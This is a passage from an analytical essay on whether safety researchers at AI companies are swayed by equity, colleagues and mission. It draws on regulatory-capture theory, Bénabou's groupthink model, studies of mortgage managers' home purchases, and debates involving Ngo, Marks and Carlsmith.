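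An invented calculation shows what the conclusion depends on. Suppose the risk of disaster is 15% if a careful company works at the frontier. If the company abstains, the risk is 20% if others build the technology just as fast, and 10% if its absence delays the technology long enough for better safeguards. If q is the probability that others build it just as fast, abstaining carries a risk of

20q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 10q per cent

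so the company should join if q is above 0.5. At 0.9, abstaining would raise the risk from 15% to 19%.

Suppose four companies each make this calculation, and each is right that q is 0.9 because the other three would carry on. If all four held back, q might drop to 0.3 and the risk to 13%, which is lower than if they had gone ahead. Each company reasons correctly, but together they end up with a higher risk than they could have had, and none of them can fix this by abstaining alone.

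Ngo thinks something like this happened with chatbots. By the end of 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had each built one, and researchers who said they were motivated by safety had important roles in all three projects. He expects that the ChatGPT team justified its launch by saying that someone else would do it otherwise. Many of the people who might have done it were other safety researchers, who had the same justification.

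The evidence is mixed on whether the technology was coming anyway. DeepMind's slow start suggests that a few people's decisions affected the timing. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao goes further, arguing that only OpenAI could have set off the race to build enormous models. Ngo disagrees, because computing power was steadily getting cheaper and somebody would eventually have used it. One commenter noted that Google, Facebook and Nvidia already had laboratories working on AI, and another estimated that the safety community sped up AI development by two to four years at most. These are guesses, but even two years would matter if people used the time well.

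Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot in 2022 was a small test of abstaining. OpenAI released ChatGPT within months, so the restraint delayed public chatbots very little. One commenter thought Anthropic had also lost a great deal of public influence, since the chatbot his grandmother uses might otherwise have been Claude. The episode supports the claim that a single company can't stop a release by waiting, but we can't infer from it what would have happened if OpenAI had waited too.

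Ngo recommends that people choose as if they were deciding for many others in their position. But this rule can also support joining an AI company. If everyone who worries about AI had stayed away from the companies, only people who don't worry would be building it. One commenter argued that critics would then have found it much harder to get politicians to listen.

The argument lets people take interesting, well-paid and prestigious jobs with a clear conscience, so their agreement is weak evidence for it, though it may still be true. Suppose that staff would believe it 95% of the time if it were true and 80% if it were false. Someone who starts at even odds and learns that a member of staff believes it should move only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. She would learn more from what people do when the premise fails. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that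 Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany would not, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, and almost everyone else stayed. They were no longer there because of the original argument, and some had other reasons by then, such as ending the war with Japan.

### The charge of rationalisation

Ngo, who worked at OpenAI after leaving DeepMind, makes the broader accusation in *What just happened?* that safety researchers did much to advance AI over the past decade and talked themselves into believing that this reduced the danger. He doesn't claim to know that the acceleration was bad overall, but he argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend, a pattern he calls pessimization, can't be trusted with great power.

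His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers developed it as a first step towards supervising systems too capable for people to check directly. It also made the products far more attractive. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a model more than 100 times larger that was not. Ngo first thought this result was conclusive, but accepted in the comments that it could considerably overstate the benefit, because the smaller model had been trained to match those particular raters' preferences.

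Another example is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a model browse the internet. Ngo remembers its leader justifying it as safety research by arguing that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. This attracted several researchers who cared about safety, and the project became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A commenter who had been at OpenAI remembered telling everyone involved that the justification was obviously poor.

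According to Ngo, the underlying problem is a style of argument. A researcher who justifies her work by its effect on the whole future has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and there are so many possible alternatives that she can nearly always find one that makes her work look helpful. One popular example was the "overhang" argument, which holds that faster progress now uses up easy improvements, so later and more dangerous progress will be slower. Ngo observes that people applied this to algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would limit the pace, until there was almost nothing left that could limit it.

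Ngo uses himself as an example. He says he joined OpenAI in large part for the prestige, and that he accepted Sam Altman's claim that faster progress in algorithms would reduce an overhang of unused computing power. Then he heard that Altman planned to raise huge sums for new chip factories, which would create more computing power. Ngo says he had been flinching away from the possibility that Altman was insincere. Flinching involves more than a frame, because a person who flinches has some idea of what she would rather not see.

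The most useful reply came from Sam Marks, who leads the team at Anthropic that works on supervising very capable systems. He agreed that he was following much the same policy as the researchers Ngo criticised, and that he should change it if it had made things worse. He conceded that the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect. But he thought Ngo had counted the work's downsides and assumed its benefits were close to zero.

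Marks pointed out that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so nearly any progress on alignment will also help sales. He thought the present situation could be much worse, because current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and people can read a rough account of the models' reasoning as they work. He also defended trying human feedback before more ambitious methods, because researchers can't tell whether a complicated method works until they know what a simple one achieves.

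Ngo answered that many things had gone better than expected through luck, and that nobody can reliably add up the costs and benefits across histories that didn't happen. A commenter, Lukas, objected that this left the charge without its main support. If Ngo couldn't show that the costs outweighed the benefits, he had to show in some other way that the arguments were too bad to be sincere. Ngo proposed treating appeals to such counterfactuals as rationalisation unless the person had already shown integrity, for example by criticising an employer. Lukas thought this would rule out too much good work. It would also make the charge very hard for an honest researcher to rebut, since the effects of safety research usually depend on what would have happened without it.

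Two pieces of evidence in the discussion count against Ngo's account. Paul Christiano, the researcher he criticises most, left OpenAI for a small organisation doing theoretical work, an unlikely move for someone seeking prestige and influence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long been much more pessimistic than the companies, had praised a follow-up to the original work on human feedback because it measured where the method broke down. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that looked bad only in hindsight.

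Marks also offered a test of his own motives. If he would be glad for every AI developer to learn his results, he is probably not doing the research to help Anthropic win. But he admitted that he publishes less than he used to, because some of the work is too dull and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some also makes models more valuable, and publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who care more about the commercial race. The studies of company publications would miss all of this unpublished work, including the part that most blurs the line between safety and product development.

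Ngo's best suggestion is that researchers state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, and say so publicly when those beliefs turn out wrong or their reasons change. This doesn't require anyone to judge sincerity. Human feedback was supposed to lead to methods for supervising systems more capable than people, and Ngo says that, roughly speaking, those methods never came. Marks's team is still working on them. If its members wrote down what they expect to achieve by a certain date and what they would do if they failed, outsiders could later check whether their reasons had changed while their job stayed the same.

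## How money and shared belief reinforce each other

When a safety researcher keeps finding new reasons to do the same job, she may have learned something, adopted her colleagues' views or protected her income. These explanations are hard to separate because income also affects what people believe. Someone who would never lie for money may still come to believe things that make her comfortable accepting it.

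Kwak thinks material and cultural capture can work together. Most regulators probably don't see themselves as trading favours for gain, but cultural influence gives them further reasons to hold views that also help their careers. An industry can also substitute one kind of influence for the other. Where bribery is legal, it is the simplest way to get a favourable decision. As laws and public scrutiny make bribes and similar inducements harder to use, cultural influence matters more. A lack of evidence that anyone paid for a decision is therefore only weak evidence that the industry had little influence over it.

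An official's response to a better offer can show what keeps a belief in place, but not what produced it. An official who sides with an industry purely for gain should switch sides for more money, while one who has adopted the industry's ideas should not. But someone who first adopted those ideas because they paid well, and now sincerely believes them, would also refuse.

### Comfortable beliefs about dangerous work

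Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with what they do. They can relieve it by changing either one, and a belief is often easier to change than a job. George Akerlof and William Dickens brought the idea into economics in their 1982 article *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*. Their example was dangerous work. People accept it at first because it pays more, according to FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996). In time, they may get used to the danger and care less about safety regulations (Yang, 2025). The economics site Econlib describes the workers in the model as fully rational people who deliberately choose to be irrational.

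An invented example shows how that could make sense. A worker has a 10% chance each year of an accident that would cost her $50,000, so she loses $5,000 a year on average. Knowing the risk also frightens her, which is as bad as losing another $1,000. If she can do nothing about the danger, she is better off believing that the job is safe, because she gets hurt just as often but isn't afraid.

Now suppose that equipment costing $2,000 a year would prevent the accident. A worker who knows the risk buys it, but one who thinks the job is safe doesn't, and loses $3,000 a year as a result. If she had to choose her belief before knowing whether such equipment would exist, believing the job is safe would leave her better off on average as long as the chance of the equipment was below 25%. She may therefore have had good reason to adopt a belief that later makes her refuse protection. In the same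 way, a safety researcher might decide, when nothing depends on her opinion, that her company is careful, and still believe it when asked whether to delay a launch.

Kwak applies the theory to a regulator who thinks her job is to protect ordinary people. If she believes that banks harm consumers, siding with a bank will make her uncomfortable. If she believes that free markets are good for ordinary people, she can side with the bank, help her own career and feel that she is doing her job. Kwak offers this as a plausible mechanism but has not measured it. The regulator acts first and adopts the belief afterwards, which reverses the usual order. A survey could show that lenient officials believe in free markets, but not whether the belief led to the leniency or followed it.

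### When denial spreads

The worker in the dangerous job could deceive herself without any help from colleagues. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asked when one person's self-deception encourages other people's. In his model, several people work on a joint project, and each eventually receives

Uᵢ = θ[αeᵢ + (1 − α)e₋ᵢ]

Here eᵢ is 1 if person i pushes ahead with the project and 0 if she stops, and e₋ᵢ is the average for her colleagues. The project's value is θ, and α is the share of her result that depends on her own choice rather than theirs. Pushing ahead costs her c. Everyone receives the same news about the project. The news is good with probability q, in which case θ is high (θ_H), and otherwise θ is low (θ_L).

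People also care about how they feel while they wait for the result. If s is the weight they put on hope and dread, and if we ignore discounting of the future, person i chooses whether to push ahead by looking at

−ceᵢ + (1 + s)E[Uᵢ]

where E[Uᵢ] is the result she expects. When the news is bad, she can accept it and stop. Or she can deny it, by explaining it away or not thinking about it, and push ahead in good spirits. Denial doesn't make her completely confident. If she knows that she habitually ignores bad news, then the fact that she can't recall any tells her nothing, and she believes in success only with the original probability q.

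If denial has no cost apart from the mistakes it causes, its advantage over acceptance is

D = sr[θ_H − θ_L + (1 − α)λθ_L] − [c − (1 + s)αθ_L]

where r is her confidence that the news was good and λ is the share of her colleagues who accept that it was bad. The first part is the value of the extra hope, and the second is the cost of acting on it. Colleagues matter only through λθ_L. If θ_L is negative, so that pushing ahead after bad news does harm, each colleague who denies the news makes denial more attractive to her. If θ_L is positive, each colleague who denies it makes denial less attractive. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

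Suppose five people share a project's results equally, so α is 0.2. There is a 90% chance of good news, after which the project is worth 10. Pushing ahead costs 1, and s is 0.25. After bad news, the project is worth −10, so each person who pushes ahead costs every member of the team 2.

Suppose the news is bad and four members accept it. If the fifth accepts it too, everybody stops and she gets 0. If she denies it, she spends 1 on effort and loses 2, but enjoys hope worth 2.2 while she waits, for a total of −0.8, so she is better off accepting the news.

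But if the other four deny the news, she will lose 8 because of them whatever she does. If she accepts it, she loses the 8 and also suffers dread worth 2, for a total of −10. If she denies it, she spends 1 and eventually loses 10, but has hope worth 2 in the meantime, for a total of −9. Denial is now the better choice for her, although the news is the same.

Denial doesn't spread this way if the project is still worth 2 after bad news. In that case, each person who pushes ahead gives every member 0.4, which is good for the team but too little to justify that person's own effort.

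| Value after bad news | Colleagues | If she accepts the news | If she denies it | Advantage of denial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | Accept it | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| −10 | Deny it | −10 | −9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Accept it | 0 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 2 | Deny it | 2 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

She is tempted to deny the news about the milder project too, but less so when her colleagues deny it, because their extra work makes the truth easier to bear. Bénabou thinks such optimism can be valuable morale, since it gets people to do useful work they would otherwise leave to others.

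With the harmful project, the same team can settle into either shared realism or shared denial. For both to be possible, the harm colleagues do must be large enough:

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

In the example this is 2 < 8, and both outcomes are stable if s is between about 0.19 and 0.30. Below that range everyone faces the facts, and above it everyone denies them. Within the range, each member of a team in denial would get 0 instead of −9 if all five changed their minds. But a member who changes her mind alone gets −10, so nobody wants to go first.

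Money can move a team from realism to denial, and colleagues can then sustain the denial without it. Suppose the members receive equity that raises the value of success from 10 to 15. Denial now has an advantage of about 0.3 even for someone whose colleagues all accept the bad news. Once everyone denies it, taking the equity away doesn't restore realism, because at the old value of 10 denial still has an advantage of 1 for anyone surrounded by deniers. An investigator who arrived after the equity was removed would see people with no special financial stake agreeing with each other, and might conclude that money had nothing to do with their belief.

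Bénabou also considers teams whose members aren't equals. A manager who ignores bad news can put workers out of work, while a worker's excessive optimism does the manager little harm. Workers therefore have much more reason to copy their manager's attitude to bad news than the manager has to copy theirs. Unlike deference to status, this doesn't require workers to admire the manager. They copy the manager because facing the facts is more frightening when the person in charge won't.

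### What the model assumes

The model assumes that people enjoy hope and have some control over what they take in. Bénabou cites experiments by David Eil and Justin Rao, and by Markus Möbius and colleagues, in which participants learned how they ranked on intelligence. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and more accurately after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact rank. The bias disappeared when experimenters assigned ranks at random, so people apparently resist bad news about themselves more than bad news in general.

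Bénabou gets similar results in another version of the model, which doesn't assume that people distort what they know. Instead, they prefer to find out later and can avoid information altogether. One person's ignorance then adds to the risks others face, which can make them less willing to find out as well.

A more important limitation for real teams is that nobody in Bénabou's model learns from colleagues. Everyone has the same news, and each person forms her belief without first seeing who has stopped work. Bénabou left learning out on purpose, to show that denial can spread without it. But a researcher who sees four respected colleagues abandon a project will probably wonder what they know, and if they continue, she may reasonably become more confident. Her agreement could then be ordinary learning, even though it looks exactly like shared denial. Bénabou also acknowledged that nobody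 had yet formally studied such motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, so his evidence about organisations came from case studies and official investigations.

AI companies resemble the organisations he considers most at risk. They work on a new and complex technology that is likely to be very profitable but has a small chance of causing disaster, and many of their people have skills, reputations or shares that would lose value if the work stopped. But safety researchers differ from most employees because the company hired them to look for bad news, and many joined because they expected it. A researcher may also gain professionally from finding a serious fault, so denial could deprive her of a benefit that the example leaves out.

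The same reasoning applies to people outside the companies. A schoolteacher would also suffer if advanced AI caused a disaster, and she could do very little to prevent it, so she too has a reason not to think about it. In the model, outsiders can fool themselves about the danger too. Insiders differ mainly in how much they stand to gain if things go well.

### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

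If bankers had only pretended to believe in the housing boom, they would probably have acted differently when nobody at work was watching. Bénabou points out that employees owned 30% of Bear Stearns until its last day. Many of them lost their savings along with their jobs. But people may keep their employer's shares out of loyalty, so owning the shares is imperfect evidence of what they believed.

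In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used public records to find which homes 400 finance employees had bought and sold from 2000 to 2010. They took the names from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitisation, the business of turning loans into securities. Most of the employees were vice presidents, managing directors and other middle managers who bought, sold or priced mortgage securities.

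Cheng and colleagues compared these managers with 400 analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms and also received large bonuses during the boom. The lawyers were about the same age as the managers and worked in the same places. If the managers knew a crash was coming, they should have sold homes before it, or at least avoided buying more.

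They did neither. In 2005, near the peak, the managers bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12.1 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for already owning several homes, the gap with the analysts was 6.8 per 100 and very unlikely to be due to chance, while the gap with the lawyers was smaller and could have been. The gap with the analysts was even larger in Southern California, where prices rose and fell much more than in New York.

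The managers' timing also cost them money. Cheng and colleagues calculated how each person's purchases and sales compared with keeping the homes they had owned in 2000. The managers did about 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Managers who issued mortgage securities did worse than those who invested in them, although critics most often suspect the issuers of having known the truth. Managers at the firms whose shares fell most did worse than those at the firms whose shares performed best.

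This is good evidence that most of these managers did not expect a general fall in house prices, but weaker evidence about what they thought of the loans they handled. A manager might have expected borrowers with poor credit to default while prices in her own expensive neighbourhood held up. The records also omit other investments, so a few managers could have protected themselves by betting against housing shares, though such bets were costly and awkward.

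Bonuses might explain some of the purchases. Among managers who bought homes and whose income the researchers could find, average income was $246,000 before the boom and $339,000 during it. A manager who knew that such pay wouldn't last should have spent less on a home relative to her income. Instead, the average price rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times income, though these data are noisy.

A belief can be sincere and still be influenced by money. Cheng and colleagues note that badly designed pay can distort beliefs, and their tests can't show why the managers failed to see the crash coming. Perhaps people at the centre of the mortgage business had more reason to hope that house prices would hold up. Or people who already trusted house prices may have been more likely to choose that business.

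Property lawyers are a useful comparison with the managers because they understood housing but didn't sell mortgage securities. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012), a preliminary draft, found that the lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. This suggests that some informed people could see the danger. But property lawyers also earn more when the housing market is busy, so they too had a financial interest in the boom.

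### Why shares can't reveal what AI staff believe

This test would be hard to repeat using safety insiders' share sales. A homeowner who expects a crash should sell because she can use the cash afterwards, but someone who expects an AI catastrophe may have no use for it.

Suppose an employee has shares worth $1 million that will triple in value unless there is a disaster so severe that money becomes useless. If she puts the chance of disaster at 5%, she can expect $2.85 million of usable money by keeping the shares and $0.95 million by selling them. If she puts it at 40%, the figures are $1.8 million and $0.6 million. She should keep the shares in both cases, so we can't infer from her decision which probability she believes. The shares still give her a reason to hope that the company does well and to dislike evidence that it should slow down.

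### An argument about equity at Anthropic

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's online post about joining Anthropic led to an argument about this conflict of interest. A critic asked why he felt comfortable accepting equity when he would be working on Claude's character. The critic thought that anyone in such a job should first make sure they wouldn't lose a huge sum by concluding that further training or release was unsafe.

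Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the equity for now and keep reconsidering. He wanted to be able to donate money, but he also cared about security, freedom in his later career and helping his family. He pointed out that a cash salary can bias people too, since an employee may keep quiet to avoid losing it.

Another Anthropic employee, who also held equity, thought it had little effect on decisions. This employee argued for commercially costly measures inside the company and might never have thought about the shares while doing so. To this employee, the "social and professional environment" seemed to distort judgement far more. The employee guessed that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had at least ten times as much influence as equity on how someone thinks about these questions.

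One reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so never thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders could reasonably suspect it had one. The employee also listed other likely biases, including a secure, high-status job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of having inside knowledge, but remained quite sure that equity accounted for a tiny part of the total bias.

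Bénabou describes an experiment by Guy Mayraz in which participants had to predict a future price at which they would either buy or sell. They earned money for accuracy, but their predictions still varied with whether they stood to gain from a high price or a low one. An employee could be similarly biased about a model's safety without ever thinking about her shares.

But the experiment doesn't show that equity matters more than colleagues do. If people can't observe how money affects their own judgement, they probably can't measure how their friends affect it either. The employee may still be right about which effect is larger.

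Money and shared belief are also not fully separate. Colleagues' equity may have influenced the opinions an employee hears every day, so she could absorb views shaped by it even if she accepted no shares herself. Another participant concluded that safety staff should refuse equity and also have an explicit plan for resisting the beliefs of the people around them. This participant thought that pessimists about AI needed such a plan too, but that it was reasonable to hold company staff to a higher standard.

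Equity may also help in arguments inside a company. An employee with shares can tell colleagues that a delay is the right thing to do even though it will cost her money too. Outsiders are less likely to find this convincing, because they struggle to tell what is in the company's interest. Some people even think that companies warn of extinction because doing so is good for business.

### Shares promised to charity

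The employee who defended equity had pledged half of theirs to charity, and Anthropic matches such gifts. A participant who helped colleagues plan their donations said that relatively early employees could have up to half of their equity matched at three to one, and later employees up to a quarter at one to one.

If an early employee with $8 million in shares pledges half to charity and the company adds $12 million in matching shares, charities will receive $16 million and she will keep $4 million. If a safety decision then halves the share price, she loses $2 million and the charities lose $8 million. Without the pledge, she would have lost $4 million and the charities nothing. The pledge halves her selfish reason to oppose the decision, but it also gives her a charitable reason, involving four times as much money as she now stands to lose herself.

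This charitable reason may be harder to resist. A conscientious researcher will probably distrust her wish to get rich, but she may not distrust her wish to fund medical research or more work on AI safety. She is partly right, because the good her donations would do is a real benefit to weigh against the risk when the company is deciding what to do. But that benefit is irrelevant to whether a model is dangerous, and a pledge to donate doesn't prevent it from affecting her judgment of the danger.

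Giving up her own shares wouldn't remove this motive either. The employee in the discussion pointed out that colleagues held far more equity in total and wanted to support very similar causes, so even without any shares, the employee would have had about 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. The employee offered this as a reason not to worry about one person's equity. It also means the whole group has a large common stake in the company's success, and Bénabou expects shared beliefs to be most resistant to bad news when a group has such a stake.

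Donors may even increase that stake for the sake of charity. The participant who helped with donation plans believed that many colleagues had used the proceeds of earlier share sales to buy more shares through their options, because this could greatly increase how much they could give later. This makes sense if the shares keep rising and there is plenty of time to spend the money. A critic replied that wealth set aside for later is useless if a catastrophe comes first. Someone who waits to donate is therefore relying on a hopeful view of AI, which her job may require her to question.

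The difference in matching could help separate the effect of money from that of surroundings. Employees who joined shortly before and shortly after the terms changed would have much the same colleagues but different amounts of charitable money tied to the company. Their anonymous forecasts of which safeguards will fail could then test the effect of money as well as that of social pressure. If employees with the more generous match were too optimistic more often, equity would be a likely cause, provided the two groups had similar experience and similar holdings apart from the match. If both groups were equally overconfident, that would fit the employee's view that surroundings matter more, but a stake shared by everyone at the company could also have influenced both groups.

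## Whether a theory about regulators fits employees

Kwak's theory is about officials who oversee firms from outside, and most work on capture in AI is also about government. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, for example, reports 27 patterns by which corporations get regulation and public bodies to serve their interests. Safety researchers at AI companies spend far more time than regulators do with the people they check, so identity, status and friendship should affect them more. But every company tries to influence its own staff, so it is harder to say when that influence amounts to capture.

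### Kwak's five conditions

Kwak lists five conditions that should make cultural capture especially important. The industry's representatives resemble its regulators, and the two groups have many social connections. The industry has high status and a social purpose that regulators can identify with. The fifth condition is that the issues are technically complex and nobody can easily tell who would benefit from each policy. Kwak offers these as reasonable expectations and doesn't test them.

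Financial regulators resembled the people they regulated partly because staff moved between regulators and the industry. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Safety researchers at AI companies resemble their colleagues even more, since many have the same training as the engineers who build the models. But they also resemble safety researchers elsewhere. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected papers on AI safety using a list of 35 labs that includes Anthropic, Meta and Google Research alongside nonprofits, university centres and the UK AI Security Institute. Resemblance alone therefore can't explain why a researcher would move towards her employer's views and away from those of similar people outside the company.

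AI companies also have a social purpose. In an interview with the economics site ProMarket, Kwak said that most bank regulators before the crisis wanted to protect banks and keep capital flowing. The banks wanted much the same, so regulators felt they were all working together. AI companies make grander promises. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's aim of ensuring that AI "benefits everyone". A researcher who joined to reduce the dangers of AI can easily share that aim, which may make her trust the company more. The aim also gives her a standard to hold the company to, which a bank examiner lacks if the bank only promised to make money.

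The industry also has high status. Kwak thought cultural capture was likely in technology because people see it as the future, in a way they don't see coal mining. But the bank regulators he wrote about dealt with people who had higher status and earned far more than they did. A safety insider already shares in her company's prestige and high pay, so she has less reason to be impressed by her colleagues' status and more reason to fear losing her place among them. Someone who admires an executive may come to believe him when he says a model is safe, while someone afraid of losing her place may disbelieve him and say nothing.

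On social connections, Kwak mentions the offshore oil platform inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. An employee of their agency, the Minerals Management Service, said that almost all of them had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had lifelong friends in the industry. Safety insiders have close ties to their colleagues, but many also have friends among the companies' critics. Those friends may not voice every kind of criticism, however. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used network data to study a divide between researchers in AI safety, who have traditionally worked on problems such as alignment and existential risk, and researchers in AI ethics. An insider may often hear from friends that her company is rushing towards dangerous systems, but seldom that its current products treat people unfairly. Her friends could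 then keep her critical of the company on the first issue but not the second.

According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the companies have no clear method for training models that reliably do what their developers intend, and tests are becoming less reliable at telling a misaligned AI agent from an aligned one. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is prone to regulatory capture because innovation is fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know more than their regulators. This knowledge gap is smaller for employees, who can often run a test themselves. But they can hardly judge better than regulators who would gain from delaying a launch by three months. The company would lose revenue immediately, while the public would gain only if the company used the time to make the model safer and no rival released something worse in the meantime. Kwak expects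 people to rely on trust and prestige when the evidence can't settle a question, and experts may do this too.

Kwak told ProMarket that organised opposition can limit an industry's influence. Many technology companies want net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, but telecom companies oppose it, so officials hear from both sides. The housing boom had no organised opponents, because it seemed to be helping more people own homes. Within an AI company, the safety staff may be the only people whose job includes arguing for delay. If they adopt the executives' view, probably nobody else will argue for delay.

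Safety insiders therefore meet all five conditions at least partly, so on Kwak's theory we should expect some cultural capture among them. But most engineers at a prestigious technology company would also meet the conditions, so meeting them is weak evidence that anyone's judgement has changed.

### What an employee could be diverted from

A bank examiner who starts to act on a bank's behalf fails the public she works for. A safety researcher at an AI company works for the company, which pays her and can expect some loyalty. If she helps it launch a product, she is doing her job, even if the launch is a mistake. American law generally forbids employees to give away trade secrets or to work against their employer's business while on its payroll, but it doesn't require them to share the executives' beliefs.

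She also has no public mandate. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested judging whether an industry has captured an agency by comparing the agency's policies with the intent of the laws it carries out. The closest thing a safety team has to such a law is its company's published safety framework, but the company can rewrite that, often with the team's help. If a new version allows more risk, outsiders can't easily tell whether the staff have lowered their standards or found that the old limit was badly chosen.

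A researcher's writing from before she joined the company is a better benchmark, because her employer can't revise it. Suppose she once argued that no company should release a model with dangerous biological abilities until outsiders had tested its safeguards. If she later supports releasing such a model without outside tests, others can ask what changed her mind, and she may have a good answer.

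The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, uses a definition that would exclude many safety teams. He thinks of capture as the result of a war in which firms defeat an agency and make it their vassal. He doesn't count it as capture if a legislature meant a regulation to serve an industry from the start. A company creates its own safety team, sets its budget and can close it. If the executives only ever wanted the team to make products acceptable to customers and governments, a team that does this isn't captured under Posner's definition. The definition fits better if the company promised the team independence and later took it away.

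A safety researcher also chose to join the company, so she may already have agreed with much of its outlook. Suppose researchers rate their agreement with that outlook from 0 to 10. Outsiders average 4, new recruits 7, and the same recruits 8 after three years. If outsiders' views haven't changed, the gap between the two groups has grown from 3 points to 4, so whatever happened inside the company accounts for only a quarter of it.

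Some safety insiders helped create their employer's outlook. Shane Legg, who leads Google DeepMind's safety council, co-founded the company, and several of Anthropic's founders had worked on safety at OpenAI. Their companies can't have converted them to beliefs they brought with them. But they may influence newcomers more than a sales manager could. A recruit who would distrust a commercial argument for releasing a model may accept the same argument from a researcher she has admired for years, because that researcher is known for worrying about the dangers.

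### When staff change the company

Kwak's contrast between bank regulators and the Environmental Protection Agency suggests that a strong sense of mission can protect officials from capture. Some critics even say that environmental groups have captured the agency, though Bagley and Revesz reject this. The agency's staff also have outside allies in large campaign groups, which on some kinds of environmental policy can put much the same pressure on officials as industry does.

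Like environmental officials, safety researchers at AI companies have allies, in their case the wider safety movement. But the researchers' employers claim to share their mission, while an environmental official's mission puts her in conflict with the companies she regulates.

If a company really shares a safety researcher's mission, she may be able to change the company from within. Kwak notes, citing the legal scholars Livermore and Revesz, that daily contact with an agency's staff can change the views of its politically appointed head. Executives who work with safety researchers every day could come to share their worries in the same way. Safety staff have influenced companies. Geoffrey Irving helped turn DeepMind towards language models, and others there won the argument about how researchers should answer questions on human extinction. But Irving's influence helped DeepMind catch up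 with a rival, so a company can listen to its safety researchers without becoming more cautious.

Convergence is harder to measure when two groups influence each other. Suppose a safety team puts the risk of a serious accident at 30% and the executives put it at 10%. Each year, the team moves a fifth of the way towards the executives' estimate, and the executives move a tenth of the way towards the team's. After one year the estimates are 26% and 12%, and in the long run both approach 17%. A survey of the team alone would show its estimate nearly halving, which would look like capture. A survey of the executives alone would show theirs rising by two thirds. Each group influenced the other, but the team's estimate moved twice as far.

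The team's concession could still matter more than these numbers suggest. Executives can overrule a team they haven't persuaded, while the team has no such power over them. If executives approve a launch whenever they think the risk is below 20%, the team's influence on them doesn't change the decision in this example, but the company loses the warning it would have had from a team that still put the risk at 30%.

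### Auditors, risk managers and ethics staff

Internal auditors, like safety researchers, check the organisation that pays them. Reminding auditors of their professional code can make them stricter, but safety researchers have no comparable code. Auditors usually report to a board committee as well as to management, and they mostly compare what the organisation does with a written standard. Safety researchers often have to predict what a new system might do, without an agreed standard for what is safe enough.

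A bank's risk managers do work closer to that of safety researchers. Risk managers estimate possible losses, limit what traders may do, and often must give an opinion while a profitable deal is waiting. They may also use much the same models as the traders, and so overlook the same dangers. After the crisis, the Federal Reserve began requiring the largest American banks to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and a committee of the board. An AI company can give its head of safety similar access, but it is usually free to decide whether to do so.

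Risk managers mainly protect the bank from losses that its owners would bear first. Safety insiders are also supposed to protect people with no connection to the company, so their purpose is more like a regulator's. But their daily work and the pressures on them are more like a risk manager's than a regulator's or an internal auditor's.

Staff who work on AI ethics inside technology companies may be closer still. Those interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over what product teams did about them. Many admitted knowing little about how product teams made decisions. They also struggled to persuade those teams, because many of the harms were speculative and hard to quantify. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought it right that product managers had the final say.

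That person may have absorbed the company's outlook, or may think that someone has to be in charge. Either way, the company could release the product with the same faults. An ethics team with little authority can fail to stop a harmful product even if all its members still think as they did when they joined.

Fear can have the same effect. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), another interview study, found that people who pressed ethical concerns at technology companies did so at great risk to their careers. Some were nervous about being recorded or quoted, especially if they still worked in the industry. Such people may say little in public, and outsiders may mistake their silence for agreement. Safety researchers may be in a stronger position, particularly at a company whose reputation depends on safety, but they too rely on the company for their jobs.

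### The problem of proof

Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture was the decisive cause of a regulator's decision. People form beliefs for many reasons, and social influence mostly strengthens beliefs that also have plausible arguments behind them. Experiments can separate people's motives, but he doubts that anyone could run them on real regulatory policy. He also lists other causes of financial deregulation, including academic finance, conservative think tanks and presidents who appointed officials already in favour of it.

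He replies that dismissing social influence because it is hard to test would ignore common sense. A government that guards only against bribery leaves its officials open to every other kind of pressure. This is a good reason to take easy precautions, but a weaker reason to take burdensome ones, because it leaves the size of the effect unknown.

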